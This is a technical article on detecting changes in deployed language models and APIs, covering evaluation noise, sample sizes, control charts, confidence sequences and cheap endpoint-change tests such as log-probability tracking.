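*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on scores by running four open models at zero temperature under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a competition exam with only 30 problems, but about 1 point on MATH500, which has 500. Models that didn't reason at length varied by less than 2 points on either. Computing with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation, but a customer who rents a model cannot choose the number format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that even the choice between two common 16-bit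 formats changes answers on identical hardware. Its partial remedy, which recomputes at higher precision only when the top candidates for the next token are nearly tied, stopped helping once the server handled eight or more requests at a time.

Setting the temperature to zero leaves only small variation between runs, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against it because it changes the model's behavior and can bias the score. If users get answers at a temperature of 0.7, a sentinel set run at zero doesn't measure the system they use. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise without changing the temperature.

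Related items can make a set look more precise than it is. Kaplan expanded each of 30 questions into six paraphrases, which gave 180 prompts per dimension and, he reports, enough precision to detect shifts of a few percentage points. But a change that affects one paraphrase will often affect the other five, so he treats the 30 questions as the independent units. If the results of m paraphrases have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times that of m unrelated items. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.5, so 180 prompts give about as much precision as 51 unrelated ones.

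The same applies to several questions about one document or one question in several languages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test and almost doubled it on a multilingual one. Results can also be correlated when the items have no visible relation. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that precision grows in proportion to the number of items only if overall capability is the only factor linking the results. Real items share other factors, so each additional item adds less precision than the formula predicts.

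### Paired comparison

A team can compare two runs by their total scores or item by item. In an item-by-item comparison, called a paired comparison, items with the same result in both runs don't affect the change in score. The change is the number of items that went from fail to pass minus the number that went from pass to fail, all divided by the total number of items. This removes the noise caused by differences in difficulty between items.

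*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calculates how far apart two models must score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to reach the usual 5% significance level. For models that solve about half the problems, the gap must be 11 points when the analysis compares only totals, 8 points when it pairs the models' results on each question, and between 2 and 4 points when it also averages many answers to each question. Two runs of one system have more in common than two models do, so a sentinel set should usually benefit more from pairing.

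### The minimum detectable change

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a set would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. A formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* simplifies to

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × √(v/n)

where n is the number of items and v is the variance that a single item adds to the difference between runs. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons on an unchanged system, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

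If a set has 200 items and a pass rate of 90%, and the team compares only the totals, v is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, and the minimum detectable change is 2.8 × √(0.18/200), or about 8.4 points. In a paired comparison, v is roughly the share of items whose result differs between the two runs. If that share is 6%, the minimum detectable change falls to 2.8 × √(0.06/200), or about 4.8 points.

Solving for n instead gives the number of items needed for a given change:

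n = 7.85 × v / (change)²

To detect a change of 3 points, the team needs about 1,570 items if it compares totals, or about 520 if it compares item by item. To detect a change half that size, it would need four times as many items with either method.

These figures assume that the items are independent, that the system answers each one once per run, that the judge doesn't change, and that enough items change for a bell curve to describe the chance variation. They also assume that the 6% includes the items that change because of the decline. For a decline of 4.8 points, nearly all the changed items must then have gone from pass to fail. If chance alone changes 6% of the results and the decline adds more, v is larger. The 200 items can then detect only declines of about 7 points or more, and detecting a decline of 3 points takes about 780 items. A team should first measure the share of results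 that change when the system hasn't, and treat the earlier, lower figures as the best case. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does such calculations and can also simulate correlated results.

By the same arithmetic, a small group of items can reliably detect only a large decline. With 40 items and a 90% pass rate, the rate would have to fall by roughly 20 points.

Repeated runs can partly make up for a lack of items. If the 6% is entirely chance, averaging five runs before a suspected change and five after it lowers the minimum from 4.8 to about 2.2 points. A team with many earlier runs can compare tonight's score with the average of those runs. Almost all the noise then comes from tonight's run, so the minimum is about 3.4 points, provided the system was stable throughout the earlier period.

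However, repeated runs only measure more precisely how the system does on these particular items. To draw conclusions about similar tasks outside the set, the team also has to account for a change affecting some tasks more than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example comparing two models on 198 questions, where asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, getting below about 6.6 points would require more questions, no matter how many times each one was repeated.

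### Predicting a full benchmark from a small subset

With hundreds of items per group, a sentinel set becomes expensive to run every night. Benchmark researchers face the same problem and have tried to predict a model's full score from a few well-chosen items. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes the early methods, which all use results from models that have already taken the whole benchmark. Anchor Points (2024) groups items that the same models tend to pass or fail, keeps one item from the middle of each group, and weights it by the group's size. tinyBenchmarks (2024) uses item response theory to fill in the missing results. metabench (2025) divides the range of ability into bands and keeps the most informative item for each.

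In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods of estimating a new model's full benchmark score from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks. When the new models came from the same pool as the earlier ones, a random sample was off by 4.8 points on average, and the best method was off by 2.7. Careful item selection contributed little to that improvement, since a method that picked items at random and then fitted a regression to earlier models' results was off by only 2.9.

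The advantage disappeared when the new models were better than the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. The random sample's error stayed about the same, at 4.6 points, but the error of the method that had been best rose to 12.8. With 200 items, the random sample's error fell to 2.0 points, while the other method's was still 11.1. Only one method beat random sampling on average, by a small margin. It starts from the average of a random sample and uses the earlier models only to adjust it. When the new models were similar to the earlier ones, doubling the random sample to 100 items reduced its error to 3.3 points, which closed most of the gap with the best method.

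More recent work has improved the predictions but still depends on earlier models. Bowyer and colleagues reduce the error by choosing items differently and using a more flexible regression, and they too learn from earlier models' answers. *cua-speedrun* (2026) selects 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of how well agents operate a computer, and gets an error of 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for a randomized selection. But with 49 or 51 tasks, the same method's error was above 4 points, so much of the gain at 50 may be luck.

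Although these methods estimate scores across many models and a sentinel set is used to detect changes in one, the weakness probably carries over. A selected item can represent its group only if models that pass it also pass the other items. That pattern comes from working models, and a fault such as a truncated memory or a stray Thai character may break it. A random sample within each group does not rely on the pattern, so it is safer when the next fault cannot be predicted.

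Random sampling conflicts with the advice to prefer items of middling difficulty. A team can reconcile the two by removing most of the items that the system always passes or always fails, then sampling at random from the rest. The score will then be lower than the system's average on real tasks, so the team can use it to track change but not to tell customers how often the system is right.

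## When a moved score should raise an alarm

The 5% false-alarm rate behind the minimum detectable change applies to each comparison, so a team that runs its set every night can expect about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged system. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after t nights is 1 − 0.95^t, which passes one half after two weeks and reaches 99% after three months. Testing five groups of items separately each night raises the yearly total to about 91. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested hourly with a different alarm rule. Hourly tests at the 5% rate would produce 438 false alarms a year.

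Li tested an alarm rule on streams of judge scores in which nothing changed. The rule compared recent scores with the baseline after every new observation, each time at the 5% level, and raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on another. When Li did introduce a change, the alarm came before it in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats monitoring deployed models as a case of industrial process control. The operator computes a running statistic from the scores and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection, so the operator has to decide how much delay to accept.

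### Control charts with fixed limits

The simplest remedy is a control chart with fixed limits, which factories have used since the 1920s. The team runs the set repeatedly on the unchanged system, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and sets limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. A score outside the limits raises an alarm. For a set of 200 questions with a mean of 170 correct answers and a standard deviation of 2.2, the limits are about 163 and 177, so a night with 158 correct answers raises an alarm.

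If chance variation follows a bell curve, 0.27% of nightly readings from an unchanged system fall outside limits set three standard deviations from the mean. That is one in 370, or about one false alarm a year. But if the system gets worse by one standard deviation, only 2.3% of readings fall outside the limits, so the alarm takes 44 nights on average to go off.

These figures apply when the team knows the true standard deviation. An estimate from 20 runs is typically off by about 16%. If the estimate is too low by that much, the limits are too narrow and a false alarm occurs about once every 85 nights.

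Unlike most factories, a team with a sentinel set can repeat a suspicious measurement the same night. Suppose it reruns the set whenever a reading is more than two standard deviations from the mean, and raises an alarm only if the second reading is also more than two standard deviations off in the same direction. False alarms then occur about once in 970 nights, and a drop of three standard deviations takes 1.4 nights to detect on average, compared with two nights under the original rule. The team needs a second run on about 5% of nights. The gain is smaller if the two runs share a source of noise, such as a busy server.

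### Adding up small deviations

A fixed-limit chart treats each reading separately, so ten slightly low readings in a row count for nothing. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. Each night the team takes the reading's distance from the baseline in standard deviations, counted as positive when the system does worse, and updates a running sum:

new sum = max(0, old sum + distance − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift the team wants to detect, so k = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. While the system is unchanged, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. After a decline, the distances exceed the allowance on average, and the sum grows until it passes a threshold h, often set at 5. A second sum can watch for improvements.

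*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, applies both charts to one simulated series. The readings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 until the eighth, when the mean rises to about 56.5. If the readings were counts of wrong answers, this rise would mean the system had become worse by 1.3 standard deviations.

| Reading | Distance from baseline, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum |
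|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (mean rises) | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

No reading is three standard deviations from the baseline, so the fixed-limit chart never raises an alarm, even in the three further readings that the chapter simulates. The cumulative sum passes 5 at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. The sum is less useful for dating the change, because it had been above zero since the second reading, and a team searching its change log from that point would start six readings too early.

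The chapter also gives the average number of readings before an alarm. The last column is for an exponentially weighted average, which moves a fixed fraction of the way (here a fifth) towards each new reading. The update rule for the condition works in much the same way.

| True shift, in standard deviations | Fixed limits | Cumulative sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
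| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as fixed limits do, and gives fewer false alarms. The same ratio appears in SAS's software manual *XCHART Statement*, which quotes a 1976 paper by Lucas.

Fixed limits suit sudden, severe faults, such as a broken tool or a truncated prompt. The drop from 170 to 158 would add only 4.9 to a cumulative sum, so a sum that started at zero would not raise an alarm until the next night. A cumulative sum suits slow drift and small lasting steps, such as a gradual loss of accuracy or a slightly worse model behind the same name. Many operators run both charts, which in the worst case gives a combined false alarm rate of about one in 200 nights.

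After a repair, the team can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. If the repair failed and the system is still one standard deviation worse, this head start shortens the average time to an alarm from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

The textbook values assume bell-shaped noise, which scores near a ceiling don't have. SigmaXL, a vendor of statistics software, set both charts to give a false alarm every 370 readings and then simulated strongly skewed data. False alarms came every 161 readings with the cumulative sum and every 55 with fixed limits. Small groups of easy items have the same problem. If a system passes each of 40 items 99% of the time, three failures in one night put the group beyond its limit. Chance alone produces that about once in 130 nights, more than five times as often as a bell curve predicts.

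Thresholds also don't transfer well between systems. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which looks for drift within long dialogues, set alarm rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The cumulative sum rule detected drift in 6 of 18 dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold on a different measure detected drift in more dialogues, but it also raised alarms in 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 dialogues without drift. A team should set its thresholds from null tests on its own system and check them again after each release.

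### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Any control chart will eventually raise a false alarm. A confidence sequence limits the chance that this ever happens. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of confidence intervals that is valid over an unlimited period. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned look. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains it, so the team can look as often as it likes.

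GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a software library for evaluating AI systems, explains the method through betting. Suppose a system normally gets 15% of the set's questions wrong. A gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets that the rate has risen. Each time the system answers a question drawn at random from the set, the fortune is multiplied by 1.85 for a wrong answer and by 0.85 for a right one. At the normal rate this is a fair bet, because 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. If the rate stays at 15%, the chance of the fortune reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting continues, by a theorem known as Ville's inequality. If the rate rises to 25%, the fortune grows by about 3% per answer and typically reaches 20 after about 95 answers.

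The team turns bets into an interval by running a similar bet against every possible error rate. The interval contains all the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20. The team can raise an alarm once the whole interval lies above the highest error rate it will tolerate. The tolerance matters because an alarm should go off for harmful changes but not for harmless ones, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues.

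The main drawback is delay, especially after a long healthy period. In the betting example, 200 answers at the normal rate would typically shrink the fortune to about 0.0001, and the gambler would then need almost 290 extra answers to win that back. Practical versions lose less because they choose each bet from past results. GLIDE warns that its own monitor, which tracks the average since monitoring began, can be similarly slow to react, and suggests averaging only recent batches. A team that does this by restarting the test every month adds a new risk of a false alarm with each restart.

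Simulations in GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* show how long the delay can be. Each week for 50 weeks, a model judge checks 100 conversations for invented facts and people review 20 of them. The team's limit is 30% of conversations. When the true rate stays at 28%, computing a fresh interval every week gives four false alarms, while the confidence sequence gives none. In another simulation, the true rate starts climbing after week 15 and passes 30% in week 18, but the confidence sequence raises its alarm only in week 38, when the true rate is about 55%. That delay occurs at a confidence level of only 70%, which allows a 30% chance of a false alarm. A stricter level would have delayed the alarm further.

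Confidence sequences and related betting tests can still be faster in some settings. Li compared a betting test with Page–Hinkley, a close relative of the cumulative sum chart, after setting Page–Hinkley's threshold on 60 unchanged streams. When a slightly more lenient judge replaced the old one, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley. Li designed the betting test, and Page–Hinkley might have done better with a threshold tuned to a different shift.

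If a false alarm on a nightly set takes up an hour of an engineer's time, one a year is usually acceptable, and control charts are simpler than confidence sequences. A confidence sequence makes more sense when an alarm triggers something disruptive, such as an automatic return to an older version.

### Combining expert labels with automatic scores

Open-ended answers need an expert to score them reliably, and few teams can afford that for every answer. A model judge can score them all but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine the two:

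estimate = experts' average + w × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the answers that experts scored)

Suppose experts check a random 20 of 100 answers and find that 30% are wrong. The judge marks 40% of those 20 as wrong and 35% of the other 80. With w = 1, the estimate is 30 + (35 − 40), or 25%. The judge is too strict, but this raises both of its averages and cancels out in the subtraction. The remaining difference suggests that the 20 answers the experts checked happened to be slightly worse than the other 80.

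The best w reduces the variance by a fraction ρ²N/(n + N), where n is the number of expert scores, N is the number of other answers, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. At a correlation of 0.7, the 20 expert scores are about as informative as 33 would be without the judge. In a sequential test, the team must choose w from earlier runs only, just as a bet is fair only if the stake is set before the result is known. If the team does this and the experts score a random sample of answers, the estimate is correct on average even with a poor judge. A change in the judge then makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

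Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested a monitor on a small language model that answered benchmark questions. At each step the monitor combined one true label with 15 automatic ones, and from step 200 the questions became harder. The model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with around step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. Better automatic labels led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with the strongest. These gains are modest, and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. On an image task, a monitor that used only automatic labels never raised an alarm during the test, so the true labels were still necessary.

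Pooling all topics into one test can hide a drop in quality on one of them. In a simulation by Li, quality fell mildly on one topic and one scoring criterion. Separate tests for each topic detected the drop, but a pooled test never did, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate tests have to share the false-alarm budget, however. If five tests split a total budget of 5%, each gets 1%, so its gambler's wealth must reach 100 instead of 20 to raise an alarm, which takes about 50% more answers.

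### Did the system or the test change?

These rules show only that the score has changed. To find out whether the test caused the change, the team can run an unchanged reference model alongside the deployed system, as a laboratory runs a control sample. The team stores the weights and serving software of an open-weight model, runs the model on the same hardware at fixed settings, and tests it with the same questions, script and judge. If the reference model's score moves too, something in the test has probably changed.

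The team could track the difference between the deployed system's score and the reference model's, which removes changes that affect both equally. But the difference includes the noise in both scores, so the limits have to be 1.4 times as wide if the two are equally noisy. Keeping a separate chart for the reference model avoids the wider limits. The reference model should answer in a similar style to the deployed system, because a judge that starts to penalise long answers won't lower the score of a model that gives short ones.

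A rented model is a weak reference, even if its version is pinned. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's behavior had changed under a name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One component of the measured bias had halved, while another was exactly the same. How often the model reasoned before answering had also changed.

Freezing the test setup removes some of these doubts in advance. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends fixing the provider, model version, numerical precision, batch size and hardware, and rerunning a set of items with known labels whenever the provider, version, precision or decoding settings change. A team should also store the judge's prompt and the code that extracts answers. Using an open-weight model as the judge lets the team freeze it completely, though it may be less capable.

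A team that cannot keep its judge unchanged can have it rescore stored answers, as Li does to measure a judge's severity. But a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, and those scores may trigger an alarm before the stored answers' scores do. Li therefore waits for a number of further items, called the guard window, before attributing the alarm to the system.

In one experiment, the judge switched to a stricter scoring prompt. The method used 200 stored answers, rescored one for every five new items, and had a window of 50 items. It wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs. A window of 300 items reduced this to 10 runs. With only 50 stored answers, one rescoring for every 20 items and the 50-item window, the method attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the system.

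A team with a nightly set can avoid this race by having the judge rescore all the stored answers on the night of the alarm. The judge should also rescore the deployed system's own answers from before the alarm. Comparing the system's old and new answers under that night's judge shows whether the system changed, even if the judge changed too. Li's rule cannot show this, because it attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms fall within the window.

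| Deployed system's score | Reference model's score | Stored answers, rescored | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Steady | Steady | The deployed system |
| Lower | Lower | Lower | The judge, then the system |
| Lower | Lower | Steady | Anything else the two models share, such as the questions, their order or the script |
| Steady | Lower | Lower | The judge, which may be hiding an improvement in the system |

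With only 40 stored answers, a steady result cannot rule out a small shift in the judge.

### A month of chatbot judgments

In Vasilyev (2026), *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, several systems served as controls for one another. Twice a day for 30 days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026, he put the same questions to five chatbot configurations from three companies, with the second run immediately after the first. The chatbots scored 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, and 15 possible reforms on a scale from 1 to 5.

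Vasilyev shuffled the items every day but kept the same order for both runs on a given day. In every configuration, scores for the presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral's chatbot. All three companies' systems are unlikely to have drifted sharply overnight and then almost stopped, and Vasilyev concludes that the new order most likely caused the jump.

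He also acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the effect of question order from the effect of the day. Using two different orders on the same day, or one order all month, would have separated them. A sentinel set that puts many questions in one prompt should therefore keep their order fixed, or also shuffle them within each day so that order effects count as ordinary noise.

Other changes affected one company's service while the rest stayed steady. Mistral's interface changed on September 27. Its chatbot's comments became three to four times as long, and its confidence fell by about one point out of five. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less effective. On five days in the week before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, both configurations of Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores.

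Vasilyev checked these changes with permutation tests, which count how often a random division of the days produces a difference as large as the real one. For Sonnet, he tried all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29. He had picked the five unusual Opus days by looking at the scores, so testing those days would have exaggerated the evidence. Instead, he compared all days before the release with all days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5% level.

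He found all three changes by looking back over the month's data. A live alarm would have had less time to detect them, since the Opus episode lasted a week and Sonnet returned to its usual behavior for a day in the middle of its episode. A cumulative sum chart takes about ten nightly readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so a week-long shift of that size would often end before the alarm went off.

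## Cheap tests that detect a difference without measuring quality

Running a scored benchmark several times a day is expensive for anyone monitoring many models. DailyBench, a public project from 2025, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. At that rate of $1 per model per day, monitoring 189 endpoints would cost about $69,000 a year.

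Cheaper tests skip the scoring and check only whether a system's outputs from two periods could have come from the same distribution. The prompt can be a single letter, since nobody has to check the answer. Even such a simple prompt can reveal a change because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, which slightly shifts its answers even to unrelated prompts. For example, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and detected the change in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs.

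### Tracking log-probabilities

Before a language model picks a token (a word or part of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a script repeatedly sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output. For each token, it averages the log-probabilities within each of two periods and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these differences across tokens. If a token is missing from a response's list, the script gives it the lowest value on that list.

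Suppose the script sent four requests yesterday and four today, and the same three tokens came back each time.

| Candidate token | Average log-probability yesterday | Average today | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.51 | −0.60 | 0.09 |
| "I" | −1.39 | −1.24 | 0.15 |
| "It" | −2.11 | −2.05 | 0.06 |

The test statistic is (0.09 + 0.15 + 0.06)/3, or 0.10. Log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even on an unchanged system, so the script checks whether chance could produce a value this large. It pools the eight responses, then repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of four and recomputes the statistic. The p-value is the share of divisions that give at least 0.10. If no reading was more than 0.03 away from its day's average, only two of the 70 possible divisions do so: the original one and the same one with the groups swapped. The p-value is then 2/70, or about 0.03,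 so the script reports a change at the 5% level.

Eight requests are enough here because each response contains the probabilities. A log-probability of −0.51 corresponds to 60%, and −0.60 to 55%. Without the probabilities, someone would have to count how often "The" came first, and would need about 1,400 answers from each day to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

To measure the method's sensitivity, its developers built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 variants of each of five open-weight models. They made the variants by fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 example conversations, removing anything from a thousandth of the weights to all of them, or adding random noise. Each test compared ten samples per prompt from the original model with ten from a variant. The table gives detection as the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the test statistic is higher for a modified model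 than for an unmodified one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Score on 100 algebra questions from the MMLU exam | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled text | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for log-probabilities (0.864 to 0.958) and algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probabilities is their lower cost. They also detected smaller changes. They still worked well when the developers had removed one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be removed and the text comparison needed half. The costs assume one request per prompt per hour, so collecting ten samples after a change takes ten hours.

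### Watching 189 endpoints

The same researchers then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 readings with the previous 24 and reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A statistic of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, which on a logarithmic scale is ten times the shift in the toy example. This rule could therefore detect only large shifts, and the benchmark's detection rates do not apply to it.

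It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability because the weights are public. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered the rule. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 changes were real or how many others the rule missed. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

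The method also depends on providers returning log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests for log-probabilities from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

### Endpoints that return only text

The text comparison in the benchmark was Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues developed. It takes two sets of answers to the same prompts and counts the positions at which each pair of answers has the same character. If answers within a set agree more than answers from different sets, the two sources probably differ. With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of models with a median probability of 77.4%. It did worse on TinyChange because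 many of its modifications barely affect the text.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and 11 endpoints failed the test. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. A pass proves less than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, cautions that the test covers only the sampled prompts and cannot certify that a service is faithful.

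Shorter answers make text tests cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick a letter, number or color from a short list and compare how often it picks each option. Models favor different options, so five such questions, asked 250 times in total, were usually enough to tell one model from another. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they analyzed. The test suits a customer who suspects that a reseller has substituted a cheaper model, but a slight update may barely change how often a model picks each option.

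Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which even a slight update would show. The team includes all four developers of the log-probability method. They use prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely, and set the temperature as low as the endpoint allows. When two tokens are far ahead of the rest, the probability of the first is

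1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature and g is the gap between the scores that the model gives the two tokens before converting them to probabilities. Suppose an update widens the gap from 0 to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, which would take tens of thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%. If the gap had been 5 to begin with, the model would pick the first token practically every time, before and after the update.

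Exact ties for the most likely next token should almost never occur, but rounding and variation between servers make many near-ties behave like them. To find prompts that produce these near-ties, a script sends random one-token prompts three times each at zero temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each. A change that breaks the ties makes every prompt give the same answer all three times. If all five were still even ties, the chance of that happening would be only about one in 1,000.

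On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached a detection score of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Log-probabilities still did slightly better where they were available. These costs are based on a different sampling schedule from those in the table above, so the two are not comparable.

Chauvin and colleagues found usable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. The method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token of output is then invisible. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model. After a change, the old prompts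 may no longer produce ties, so the team may have to search for new ones. In this trial, setup cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

### Ignoring changes below a set size

A very sensitive test can raise alarms about changes that no user would notice. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that lets the team set a tolerance. A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 on one behavior, such as toxicity. The test then compares the distribution of scores from the current system with the distribution from the original, and raises an alarm only if they differ by more than the tolerance ε.

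The test works by betting, like the confidence sequences used to monitor error rates. For each prompt, the gambler's fortune is multiplied by

(1 + φ(original system's score) − φ(current system's score)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores have become more or less common. Dividing by e^ε reduces the gambler's payout on every bet. If the difference between the systems is within the tolerance, this reduction cancels any expected gain. If the difference is larger, the gambler's fortune can grow until it triggers an alarm.

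The tolerance is hard to choose in the abstract, so Richter and colleagues derived it from changes they considered acceptable. In one experiment, they measured how far different sampling settings shifted the toxicity scores of a Llama 3 model, and used that distance as the tolerance. The test then flagged five versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic version had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version that someone else had trained to refuse less. When the tolerance was larger than a version's true distance from the original, the test usually didn't flag that version.

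With zero tolerance, the test detected even the mildest of the deliberately corrupted Llama models in almost 80% of trials of up to 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. Allowing some tolerance requires someone to decide which behavior to score. The test can also miss a change confined to rare inputs, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when a secret phrase appears.

### Why a difference need not be a decline

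These tests can raise an alarm when a provider only moves a model to different hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes a "fingerprint" of an endpoint every few hours from 800 very short answers and compares it with an earlier one. In December 2025, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm did not distinguish this switch from a new model, and the company's confirmation does not show whether answers got worse.

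Some endpoints also vary so much that alarms carry little information. When Leshin and colleagues monitored one Kimi model at several providers in November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, triggered none. In the study of 189 endpoints, one suspected change probably came from a superficial update to the software that converts tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Miao and colleagues found that changing settings such as the system prompt could make an endpoint fail their test even though it served the right model.

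The size of the difference is not a good measure of harm either. Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems and found that the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Two endpoints can both fail nearly every problem while producing very different text, as when one endpoint in the study gave incorrect code and another gave nonsense.

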